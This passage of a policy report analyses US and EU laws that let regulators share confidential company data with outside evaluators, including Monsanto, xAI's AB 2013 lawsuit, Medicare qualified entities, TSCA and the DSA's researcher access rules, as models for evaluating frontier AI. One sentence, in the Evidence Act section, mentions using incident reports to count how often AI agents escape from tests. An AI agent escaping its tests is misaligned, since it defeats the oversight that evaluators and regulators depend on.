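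|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law was silent on health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that both it and the company considered trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as trade secrets and did not receive adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law allowed the EPA to disclose much of the data | No |

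After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and kept submitting data to get registrations. The Court wrote that such a voluntary exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto objected that the government was making it give up a constitutional right to get a licence. The Court replied that the government may restrict the sale of pesticides and that companies must accept such burdens.

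Between 1972 and 1978, by contrast, the statute explicitly promised secrecy. The EPA argued that the 1978 law overrode any property rights Monsanto had under state law. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress avoid paying for any property by passing a statute that abolished the owner's rights. So even when a statute clearly orders a regulator to share data, the government may have to compensate companies that submitted it under an earlier promise of secrecy.

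The district court had forbidden the EPA to use the 1978 provisions, but the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government for any taking. Julius Hattingh of Yale Law School instead writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that the Court struck down part of the law. This account makes the risk for legislators look greater than it was, though a large compensation bill could still deter an agency from sharing data.

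The district court had also argued that the EPA's approval of a pesticide gave the public all the assurance it needed. The Supreme Court answered that Congress, not the courts, decides how much disclosure it takes to assure the public that a product is safe. A frontier developer could similarly argue that outside evaluators don't need to see a file the regulator has already read, but under the Court's reasoning, a legislature may decide that the regulator's approval isn't enough.

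Sharing a trade secret with a few evaluators should also be easier to defend than publishing it. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because exclusive access gives its owner an advantage over competitors. The owner keeps most of that advantage if evaluators may not publish the secret, sell it or work for a competitor. Congress had a similar concern in the pesticide law, which bars the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. A developer could still object that the right to exclude others is central to owning a secret, and that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. This objection has some force, but much less than an objection that the government has published the secret.

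AI also differs from pesticides because developers generally don't need a federal registration to release a model. Hattingh suggests that a legislature could offer a registration or a safe harbour (protection from some legal liability) in exchange for disclosure. He adds that access to a market might "arguably" count as a benefit too. That is open to dispute, because in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. The Court distinguished Monsanto as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. Developers would presumably argue that their models are more like raisins than pesticides, but their own published warnings about catastrophic risk would make that argument difficult.

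### What a company can expect when the law is silent

Monsanto leaves unclear what secrecy companies can expect when the law neither promises it nor warns of disclosure. Before 1972, the pesticide law did not address disclosure, and the Court found that companies had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. The Trade Secrets Act already existed, but it punishes only unauthorised disclosure, so it does not guarantee that Congress won't authorise disclosure later. The Court added that pesticides had long been the focus of public concern and regulation, so companies should have realised that the government might one day favour disclosure.

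The federal appeals court for the First Circuit reached a different result for tobacco in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). Massachusetts wanted the power to publish the ingredients of tobacco products when this "could reduce risks to public health". According to Hattingh, the court struck down the law because Philip Morris reasonably expected secrecy, even though nobody had explicitly promised it. The court found this expectation reasonable because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

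Given how much public concern there was about cigarettes, it is hard to see why pesticide makers should have expected disclosure and cigarette makers should not. One difference is that Massachusetts planned to publish the recipes, while the pesticide law generally protected manufacturing processes and allowed the EPA to reveal them only if necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The Massachusetts standard was also very loose, because publishing almost any ingredient "could" reduce some risk. A statute that covers safety evidence but not the recipe would be easier to defend in either court.

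Hattingh worries that AI laws are now creating a tradition like the one that protected tobacco. If legislatures keep protecting AI secrets without conditions, developers can later argue that they built their businesses on that protection. In 2025, he examined bills in four states that let developers redact trade secrets from published safety documents, with little or no way for the state to challenge the redactions. He proposes that the bills forbid such redactions when the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks.

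His prediction is uncertain. The First Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in California, where many frontier developers are based, and AI has attracted public concern for most of its short commercial history. But a legislature can easily state now that regulators may share safety information, and waiting might cost a lot. A legislature that has already promised not to publish trade secrets should also clarify whether the promise covers confidential sharing with evaluators.

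### xAI's challenge in California

The main test of these arguments in AI is xAI's lawsuit against California over AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must address, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

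xAI, which develops the Grok models, argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. The takings claim has two versions, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. In one, forced disclosure is automatically a taking. In the other, it is a taking because it upsets xAI's reasonable expectations. The law's reach back to 2022 helps the second version, since a company that released a model that year had no notice that it would have to describe the data. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's is particularly general, and if California accepts it, xAI will struggle to show that the law requires anyone to reveal a valuable secret.

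In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. A developer that described a particular secret and its value could still win a similar case.

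xAI came closer on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, but courts give the government more room when the speech is commercial. Under the lenient Zauderer test, a state can usually require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Under the stricter Central Hudson test, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

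Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 could pass the Zauderer test, but he applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertising. He gave little weight to xAI's doubts that consumers would find the summaries useful. Someone choosing a model for medical questions might want to know whether its training data included medical research. He also found nothing in the statute meant to influence what xAI's models say. Still, he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim once both sides had produced more evidence.

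xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side. Its brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws can break large technology companies' control over information about their AI systems. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Even a victory for California at this stage would leave the final outcome open, because the appeal concerns only the refusal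 to block the law temporarily.

A duty to share would raise a narrower version of these problems, because the developer would report to a regulator, not the public. Sokhansanj notes that limits on public release reduce the risk of a takings claim. Those limits don't necessarily defeat a free-speech claim, however. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit continued to block a California requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports would go to the state's attorney general on request and not to the public. The companies would have had to give opinions about harmful content, and courts protect opinions more strongly than facts about a product. A requirement to file test results is therefore easier to defend than a requirement to discuss a model's effects on society, with risk assessments somewhere in between.

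### The European rules

Secrecy is also the default in the European Union. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials, even after they leave office, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The EU can't repeal a treaty article with an ordinary law, but the article doesn't protect everything a company submits. In Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission (2006), the EU's General Court held that professional secrecy covers business information only if few people know it, disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake objectively deserve protection. EU law therefore still has a harm test, whereas the US Supreme Court removed the one in Exemption 4.

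Article 78 of the EU's AI Act applies a similar duty to AI. It requires the European Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They may exchange information with one another, issue warnings, and share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Article 78 contains no general permission to give a developer's files to independent evaluators, so an EU duty to share them would need its own legal basis.

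Article 78 makes an exception for cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 law that lets owners sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Article 5 protects people who disclose a secret while exercising freedom of expression or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also protects workers who disclose secrets to their representatives when necessary, and anyone protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. These exceptions are mainly defences for someone who has already disclosed a secret, so they wouldn't give an evaluator a practical way to request a file.

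Article 1 of the directive preserves EU and national rules that require or allow public authorities to disclose information that businesses have submitted. Article 3 treats a disclosure as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. The directive therefore does not prevent a well-drafted sharing law. Because Article 78 of the AI Act is itself EU law, the safest place for such a rule would be an amendment to that Act or another EU law.

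The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, but the firm that produced it claimed that its methods were trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that a country may not adopt a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

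The case concerned a person's right to information about a decision that affected her, and it gives evaluators no right to a developer's files. But a sharing law could use the same procedure. A developer that objected to sharing would have to show the disputed material to someone independent, who could check whether the objection was justified.

### What a sharing statute should contain

The table gives invented wording for a US federal statute.

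| Provision | Example wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | "Notwithstanding section 1905 of title 18, the Agency shall give a qualified evaluator any risk assessment filed under this Act." | Officials could otherwise commit a crime by sharing |
| Notice before submission | "This section applies to information filed after it takes effect. The Agency shall describe it on every filing form." | Developers could claim that they expected secrecy |
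| Stated purpose | "The purpose of sharing is to test developers' claims about catastrophic risk." | A court could find no link between the disclosure and a legitimate public interest |
| Limits on use | "The evaluator shall use the information only for that purpose and shall not give it to a competitor. Breach is an offence." | A leak could destroy the value of a trade secret, and the Trade Secrets Act wouldn't generally cover the evaluator |
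| A hearing for the company | "The developer may object in writing within 15 days. The Agency shall decide within a further 15 days." | A company could claim that the agency ignored its objections |

A statute that lets regulators share company information mainly needs to authorize the sharing expressly and give companies notice before they file. Chrysler shows that disclosure may be unlawful without express authority, and Monsanto shows that it may be a taking, which requires compensation, if companies filed the information under a guarantee of secrecy. Later notice doesn't undo that guarantee, so a legislature that wants evaluators to see such documents should ask for the companies' consent or provide a way to claim compensation.

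The limits on use should let evaluators publish conclusions that don't reveal a secret. Otherwise, the statute would restrict evaluators in the same way developers' contracts do. The hearing needs a deadline because, as with Chrysler's lawsuit, delay itself can benefit the company. A developer has little need to win the hearing if it can put off sharing until its next model is out.

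## Laws that order a regulator to give data to named recipients

A Medicare programme is probably the clearest American example of a duty to share data with outside evaluators. Congress has also written sharing rules for chemicals, bank examinations, government data and financial risk, but most of the recipients are public officials. Under the Medicare programme, an evaluator that plans to publish a hospital's results must first give the hospital 60 days to check them and ask for corrections. After that, the evaluator can publish even if the hospital still objects.

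### How an evaluator gets Medicare data

Under section 1395kk(e) of title 42 of the US Code, the Secretary of Health and Human Services "shall make available to qualified entities" Medicare claims data for evaluating doctors, hospitals and other care providers. These entities can be public or private, but each must be "qualified (as determined by the Secretary)" to do this work, which gives the Secretary discretion over who receives the data. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has narrowed that discretion by publishing detailed criteria, so applicants know what they must prove.

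Suppose a non-profit in Ohio wants to publish how often heart patients at each local hospital have to return within 30 days. Under the eCFR's *Availability of Medicare Data for Performance Measurement* (2011), it generally needs at least three years' experience of calculating such measures, combining claims from different insurers and protecting privacy. It must also disclose any privacy violations from the past ten years. If it lacks some of this expertise, it can bring in contractors who have it.

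The non-profit also needs claims from another source, such as a private insurer. A small hospital may treat too few Medicare patients to show whether its results reflect good care or chance, and most Medicare patients are over 65, so they may not be typical of the hospital's patients. An applicant without enough other data can get conditional approval, but CMS sends it no data until it has enough.

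Next, the non-profit tells CMS what it will measure, how and where, and submits a prototype report. The process is simplest if it uses an established measure. If it designs its own, it must show that the measure improves on the established ones or covers something they miss. It can do this through a formal rulemaking or by consulting local doctors, patients, employers and insurers. If it chooses consultation and CMS doesn't decide within 60 days, the measure counts as approved, although CMS can still reject it later. This default is worth copying, because without it an agency could block an evaluation by not responding.

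Approving measures in advance works better for hospital statistics than it would for investigations, because evaluators who needed approval for each new line of inquiry would find it much harder to follow up unexpected findings.

Once CMS approves the non-profit, the non-profit and any contractors who will handle the data sign a data use agreement. The non-profit pays CMS the cost of supplying the data. CMS then sends the latest claims for the area that the non-profit's other data cover. The claims identify patients only by a code, but CMS also supplies a file that links the codes to names. The non-profit can buy further data each quarter. Its approval lasts three years, and it must report on performance at least once a year.

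Before publishing, the non-profit confidentially sends each hospital its results and the methods. During the 60-day review, a hospital can request the relevant Medicare claims and patients' names to check the calculations. The hospital can't delay the report, but if its request is still unresolved when the report comes out, the non-profit must, if feasible, publicly name the hospital and the type of request. OpenAI has more control over Apollo Research's reports, because it can keep confidential evidence out of them.

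If the non-profit misuses the data, CMS can issue a warning, demand a plan to fix the problem, put the non-profit under special monitoring or end its access. If its access ends, the non-profit has 30 days to return or destroy the data. If it breaches a data use agreement, the non-profit must also pay up to $100 for each patient whose data was involved, so a breach involving 50,000 patients could bring a penalty of up to $5 million. A penalty per patient makes sense for medical records, but it would work badly for a frontier developer's risk assessment, because a single leaked page could do most of the damage.

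### Who uses the Medicare programme

CMS's *Data Available to Qualified Entities* listed 33 certified organisations on 7 October 2026. One was a "quasi" entity, a category for registries that combine Medicare claims with clinical records. Twenty-one of the 33 report on the whole country, and the others on particular states or regions.

At first, the entities could use the data only for public reports. In 2011, some commenters asked CMS to let the entities also use it for purposes such as internal analyses and programs that pay doctors based on performance. According to the Federal Register, CMS replied that the statute barred this. Congress later relaxed the restriction, and since July 2016 the U.S. Code's *Expanding availability of Medicare data* has let entities combine Medicare claims with other data for non-public analyses, which they can sell.

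Buyers can include doctors, hospitals, employers, insurers and government agencies. An insurer can buy an analysis only if it has contributed claims covering most of its members in the area and period concerned. Nobody may use the analyses for marketing. A doctor named in an analysis generally gets 65 days' notice and a chance to correct errors. Entities can also sell the combined data to some of these groups, but any Medicare data they share on its own must be free.

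In its 2016 rule on the change, CMS predicted that the wider uses would increase interest in the programme. CMS certified 26 of the 33 current entities after the change took effect. This is consistent with the prediction but fairly weak evidence for it, because the list leaves out organisations that have left and the programme might have grown anyway. The type of organisation seems to have changed too. Most of the seven earlier entities are non-profits or public bodies, while the later ones include Boston Consulting Group, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Royalty Pharma, which buys drug royalties. All of them must still publish reports, but some may do so mainly to qualify for data they can use commercially.

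This way of paying for evaluation would be controversial for frontier AI. Evaluators who could sell private analyses to insurers or investors would depend less on developers for money. But developers would presumably worry even more about leaks to competitors if evaluators sold what they learned.

It is unclear how much the programme has improved medical care. The CMS list links to the entities' public reports but doesn't include a count of them or an assessment of their effects. Each entity must tell CMS every year how many measures it calculated, how many errors it corrected and how much the public used its reports, so CMS should be able to produce a basic assessment. Dozens of organisations are on the list, which mainly shows that they think the data are worth the fee and the paperwork.

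### Confidential chemical data

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is a closer parallel to AI because it covers information that companies want to hide from competitors, while hospital bills are sensitive mainly because of the patients. Chemical companies often claim that parts of the data they file with EPA are confidential, including chemicals' identities, production figures and manufacturing details, according to EPA's *Requesting Access to CBI under TSCA*.

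Until 2016, the Act largely limited access to confidential data to federal employees and contractors, according to Denison (2018), in *EDF comments fault EPA for deviating from the law*. Congress then rewrote section 14. The current text in the U.S. Code lists nine situations in which EPA can share confidential data. In eight of them the data "shall be disclosed", and in the other, a proceeding under the Act, it "may be disclosed".

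However, "shall" doesn't always remove the agency's discretion. EPA must give data to a federal contractor only if "in the opinion of the Administrator" the contractor needs it for its work. It must disclose data to protect people from an unreasonable risk only if the Administrator determines that disclosure is necessary. The duties to states and health workers are stronger because they mostly depend on facts about the recipient.

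For example, if a warehouse fire sends an unknown chemical over a town, a doctor treating the victims can get the chemical's identity under the emergency rule. A state health department investigating lingering symptoms a month later would use one of the slower routes. The table compares the routes.

| | State, local or tribal government | Health or environmental professional, no emergency | Emergency |
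|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A government that needs the data to administer or enforce a law | A professional at a government agency, or a treating doctor or nurse | Doctors, nurses, poison control staff, health and environmental officials, police, firefighters and other first responders |
| What they must provide | A written request, and an agreement with EPA that ensures they will protect the data | A written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement | A reasonable basis to suspect an emergency, a need for the data in treatment, or a likely exposure |
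| When EPA tells the company | At least 15 days before sharing | At least 15 days before sharing | As soon as practicable after sharing |
| If the company sues first | EPA can still share | EPA must wait for the court to rule | The company learns too late to stop it |

In an emergency, the requester can telephone EPA. EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2021) explains that staff will check who is calling, ask about the emergency and give the answer over the phone if that is most efficient. The caller has to sign a confidentiality agreement and write a statement of need only if the company asks for them, and can do both afterwards. A caller can also ask for a list of every substance reported at a particular plant, which helps when nobody knows what has leaked.

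Outside an emergency, a doctor must sign an agreement before receiving the data and can use it only for the stated need, unless the agreement or the company allows more (EPA, 2018). A lawsuit could delay the doctor's access for months. But Congress let EPA share data with states during a lawsuit, so companies can't delay law enforcement just by suing. A judge could presumably still order EPA to wait, but the company would have to persuade the judge.

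For data collected under TSCA, section 14 replaces the Trade Secrets Act with a separate offence that applies to anyone who gained access under the section, including people outside government. A recipient who knowingly and wilfully gives the data to someone not entitled to it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Doctors may still give their patients the information needed for diagnosis or treatment.

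### Why so few people ask for chemical data

Very few people seem to use the new routes. EPA's *Expanded Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information*, a 2022 document justifying the programme's paperwork, forecast six requests a year: two from governments, three from professionals outside emergencies and one in an emergency. In it, EPA lowered its estimate of the number of requesters "based on EPA experience". EPA's *Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information (Renewal)* (2026) still gives six. These figures are forecasts, but EPA would be unlikely to have kept them so low if it were receiving many requests. A separate EPA notice put the number of contractors requesting access to confidential TSCA data at 288, up from 214, though contractors need the files more often because they work for the agency.

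Staff time is unlikely to be the main reason. EPA estimated that a request takes its own staff about nine hours and takes a state about 21 hours, including reading the guidance and keeping records. California's chemicals regulator agreed that the estimates were reasonable.

Delay and extra conditions are more plausible explanations. The Act makes access for states, and for professionals outside emergencies, depend on guidance that EPA had to write, but section 14 set no deadline for it. The version for health and environmental professionals is dated June 2018, two years after the amendments. The Environmental Council of the States (ECOS, 2018), which represents state environment agencies, objected that EPA's draft rules for governments added requirements that were not in the statute. It argued that a state should have to prove only once that it can protect confidential data.

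States were still asking for a faster process in March 2025, when ECOS's resolution *State Access to Confidential Business Information Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2025) urged EPA to answer within 30 days both when a state seeks an agreement and when it requests data. The resolution doesn't report how long states wait, and it praises EPA's commitment to giving them access. It does point to a gap in the Act, which guarantees companies 15 days' notice but sets no deadline for EPA to answer states.

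EPA also describes its duty in weak terms. EPA writes on its web page about requests that the Act "allows" it to disclose confidential data, and the 2026 notice uses "authorize". Both words are accurate, since a duty to share includes permission to share, but a county health officer who reads the web page and not the statute could wrongly conclude that EPA can refuse a request that meets every condition.

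Low use doesn't necessarily mean that the law has failed, since emergency access could be valuable even if someone needs it only once a year. The low figure for states is harder to defend, because states enforce environmental law all the time. The more basic limitation for evaluators is that the Act doesn't mention them. A university toxicologist who suspects that a company's safety study is wrong has no right to its confidential data under these three routes, unless the toxicologist also holds one of the listed jobs and needs the data for one of the listed purposes.

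### Auditing the bank regulators

A regulator can also have reason to hide its own mistakes. If an AI agency ignored a warning in a developer's filing, neither the agency nor the developer would be keen to publicise the mistake. Bank regulators face this problem, and Congress has given its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a right to see their files.

Section 714 of title 31 of the US Code requires the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, among others, to make their records available to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These records include reports on examinations of individual banks and the examiners' working papers and correspondence. GAO decides how many examination reports make a statistically meaningful sample. Otherwise, a regulator could show GAO only the examinations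 that went well. The Hugging Face investigators had no such control over which transcripts they received.

GAO can therefore judge both the banks and the officials who supervised them. In April 2023, weeks after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed, it reported that supervisors had found problems at both banks in earlier years but had not escalated their response in time to prevent the failures. An evaluator who saw only the banks' documents would have missed much of what the supervisors knew and did.

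GAO could name those banks because they had closed. Its staff may not publicly identify a bank that is still open, or the customers of any bank except in limited circumstances. Such secrecy is usually defended on the grounds that naming a weak bank could start a run and make it fail. But it also means the public may not learn which bank its regulators neglected until the bank has failed. Frontier developers don't face runs, so the argument for hiding their names is weaker, though a report that described an unfixed security flaw could help attackers.

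Other limits protect the regulators and the banks. GAO needs a regulator's written consent to examine an open bank on site, and it may not audit the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. Records it obtains generally stay in the regulator's offices, as do its working papers if they identify a bank or a customer. Under a separate criminal law, a GAO employee who reveals borrowers' names or their collateral without permission can be imprisoned for up to a year. If a regulator withholds records, GAO can sue, with some exceptions. GAO is a large institution that answers to Congress, so it is better placed than a small non-profit to insist on its rights.

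### Sharing for statistics and financial stability

The Evidence Act, signed in January 2019, created a duty that covers far more data but is much easier to avoid. Under section 3581 of title 44 of the US Code, the head of an agency "shall, to the extent practicable", give a statistical agency such as the Census Bureau any data it requests for developing evidence. The duty doesn't apply if another statute forbids the sharing and leaves no discretion, or if a later statute specifically exempts the data. The Trade Secrets Act arguably wouldn't block sharing, since section 3581 authorises it.

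Section 3581 requires agencies to share data only as far as is "practicable", so an agency might refuse by saying that it is short of staff or that its records are in an awkward format. The section includes no penalty for refusing, and it leaves the White House budget office to set the procedure for requests by regulation. Wilful disclosure of information protected by federal statistical confidentiality law can lead to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, so officials risk much more by sharing data improperly than by refusing to share it.

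The Act's definition of evidence also limits how the data can be used. Statistical agencies study groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. For example, they could use incident reports to estimate how often AI agents escape from tests, but not to judge whether a particular developer's tests are adequate. Even that estimate might be hard to publish, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could guess which company it described.

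The Office of Financial Research is allowed to share data but doesn't have to, whereas the Evidence Act creates a qualified duty to share. Congress set up the Office within the Treasury in 2010, after the financial crisis, to study risks that spread from one financial company to another. The Office "may" share data with the Financial Stability Oversight Council (a committee of regulators), the Council's member agencies, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures the national economy. Recipients must keep the data at least as secure as the Office does, and they can't pass it on without the Council's permission.

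A neighbouring provision also requires the Office's data centre to make data available to the Council and its members as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities. The Bureau doesn't regulate anyone, so it gets no such guarantee, though as a statistical agency it could arguably rely on the Evidence Act instead. An outside evaluator isn't on the list of recipients and would need the Council's permission to get the data from someone who is.

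The Office's rules for its own staff may be more useful to people designing AI law. Congress ordered the Treasury to bar employees who have had access to confidential transaction data from working for or advising a financial company for a year afterwards. Frontier developers are negotiating similar cooling-off periods with evaluators one contract at a time. A statute could set one period for everyone, so evaluators wouldn't have to accept stricter terms to get access.

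### The five laws compared

Only the Medicare programme sends data to private bodies whose task is to evaluate the organisations the data describes and publish the results. TSCA covers the kind of secrets that frontier developers most want to protect, but its private recipients are mainly government contractors and health workers treating patients or responding to emergencies. None of the five laws gives an independent evaluator a right to see a company's trade secrets to check the company's claims. The table covers the main sharing rule in each law, and its last column lists penalties for recipients who misuse the data.

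| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Agency's discretion | Sanction for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare qualified entities | Public or private evaluators | Approval, a signed data use agreement and a fee | Decides who qualifies and which measures they can use | Loss of access; up to $100 per patient affected |
| TSCA section 14(d)(4) to (6) | Governments, health and environmental professionals, first responders | A request that meets the conditions | Checks the conditions, with no deadline for an answer | A fine, up to a year in prison, or both |
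| GAO access to bank records | Congress's auditor | An audit | Very little over records; can refuse on-site visits to open banks | Up to a year in prison for revealing borrowers or collateral |
| Evidence Act | Federal statistical agencies | A request for data to develop evidence | Can refuse if sharing is not practicable | Up to five years in prison where statistical confidentiality law applies |
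| Office of Financial Research | Financial regulators and the Bureau of Economic Analysis | The Office's decision to share | Broad, apart from the separate duty to regulators | General penalties for federal staff who disclose business secrets |

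## Laws that open company data to approved researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets outside researchers request a company's internal data to check how it manages risk, even if the data contain trade secrets. A public body approves the researcher and then orders the company to supply the data.

The Act's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to children, elections or public security. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers study those risks and judge whether the companies' countermeasures work. The detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures* by CRC, the Bulgarian communications regulator. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch complained in *Are Google AI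 Overviews killing media pluralism?* that this was 20 months later than planned. By mid-September 2026, regulators had reportedly approved no applications.

### How a researcher applies

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether TikTok shows more videos about self-harm to teenagers who linger on them. The videos are public, but only TikTok has records of who saw which ones.

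Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that helps enforce the Act. TikTok is based in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether the psychologist gets the data. She can apply to it directly or go through the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. Under Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, she must show that she:

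- belongs to a research organisation
- is independent of commercial interests
- has disclosed who funds the research
- can keep the data secure and protect people's privacy
- needs the data to study systemic risks or the company's efforts to reduce them, and is asking for no more than the study requires
- will publish her results free of charge.

If she meets these conditions, the coordinator "shall" approve her and send TikTok a "reasoned request" for the data. This wording creates a duty, although the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* describes it as the Irish regulator's "power". The coordinator's discretion lies in deciding whether she meets the conditions. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* argues that the law leaves coordinators too much discretion because it gives no clear standards for judging researchers.

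The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw, how a company moderates content, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features. The coordinator sets a deadline for access and decides how the researcher will get it, taking trade secrets into account. TikTok might have to send the data to the psychologist, or she might have to analyse them in a secure environment. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request, including the topic, the data requested and the terms of access.

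### What the company can do about it

TikTok can ask the coordinator to amend the request only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the request. For example, if detailed viewing logs would reveal how TikTok ranks videos, it could offer less detailed logs or tighter security.

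According to the preamble to the Commission's regulation, commercial considerations are grounds for changing how a researcher gets access, but not for automatically refusing it. This rule is sensible because a company that can only argue about how access is given has less to gain from exaggerating the danger of sharing its data.

If the coordinator rejects TikTok's proposal, TikTok can request mediation. It must pay for the mediator, and the coordinator doesn't have to take part. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands, though either side can go to court at any time.

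| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the company is based | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Company, coordinator and anyone they invite | 40 working days |

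If every step took the full time allowed, the psychologist would wait nearly eight months, not counting holidays, lawsuits or the time TikTok needs to prepare the data. The Medicare programme treats an evaluator's proposed measure as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 60 days. The EU rules have no such default, so a slow coordinator can delay a project indefinitely as long as it keeps giving reasons.

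Once TikTok provides access, it must supply whatever the psychologist needs to understand the data, such as a list explaining what each column means. It can't restrict her use of standard analytical tools unless the coordinator has agreed, and Article 40 doesn't give it a right to approve her findings. The coordinator can require a non-disclosure agreement, but the coordinator sets the terms, whereas OpenAI negotiates them directly with its evaluators. The coordinator can also end her access if she stops meeting the conditions, after giving her a chance to respond.

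### Nearly a year without an approval

One team applied for TikTok data through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team explain that they failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, they had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests or given enough proof that they could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the process hosted by the European Research Council, so inexperience is probably not the whole explanation.

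Around June, Matheson reported that the Irish coordinator had still not sent any company a reasoned request. This matters across Europe because most of the largest platforms and search engines have their EU base in Ireland. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that no application under Article 40(4) had been approved anywhere, according to a live account by the media scholar Axel Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

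Weller's account seems to conflict with a report from earlier that month, but hers is more likely to be right. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, which it sent to the German coordinator in October 2025 to find out how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary.

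Researchers want the data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* reports that 116 of them answered its survey about their needs in 2025. Weller said that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval. Applicants need a data management plan and a privacy risk assessment, and must meet international security standards.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because the records could show what a teenager watched and when, and an early leak could discredit the whole system. Platforms have argued that researchers would handle such data carelessly, though Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data.

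Still, careful vetting doesn't have to be this slow. A French committee that controls access to confidential government data handles nearly 750 applications a year and covers 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Its work is easier in some ways because it is well established and deals with public administrations, while the coordinators are new to this and expect companies to challenge their decisions. The first few approvals may therefore take much longer than later ones. But a frontier AI model can be obsolete within a year, so an evaluator who waited this long might receive data about a model no longer in use.

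### Public data and the case against X

The main enforcement action over researcher access concerns a different rule, Article 40(12), which covers data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, but they must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity. The right is useful because reading posts one at a time is impractical in a study of millions.

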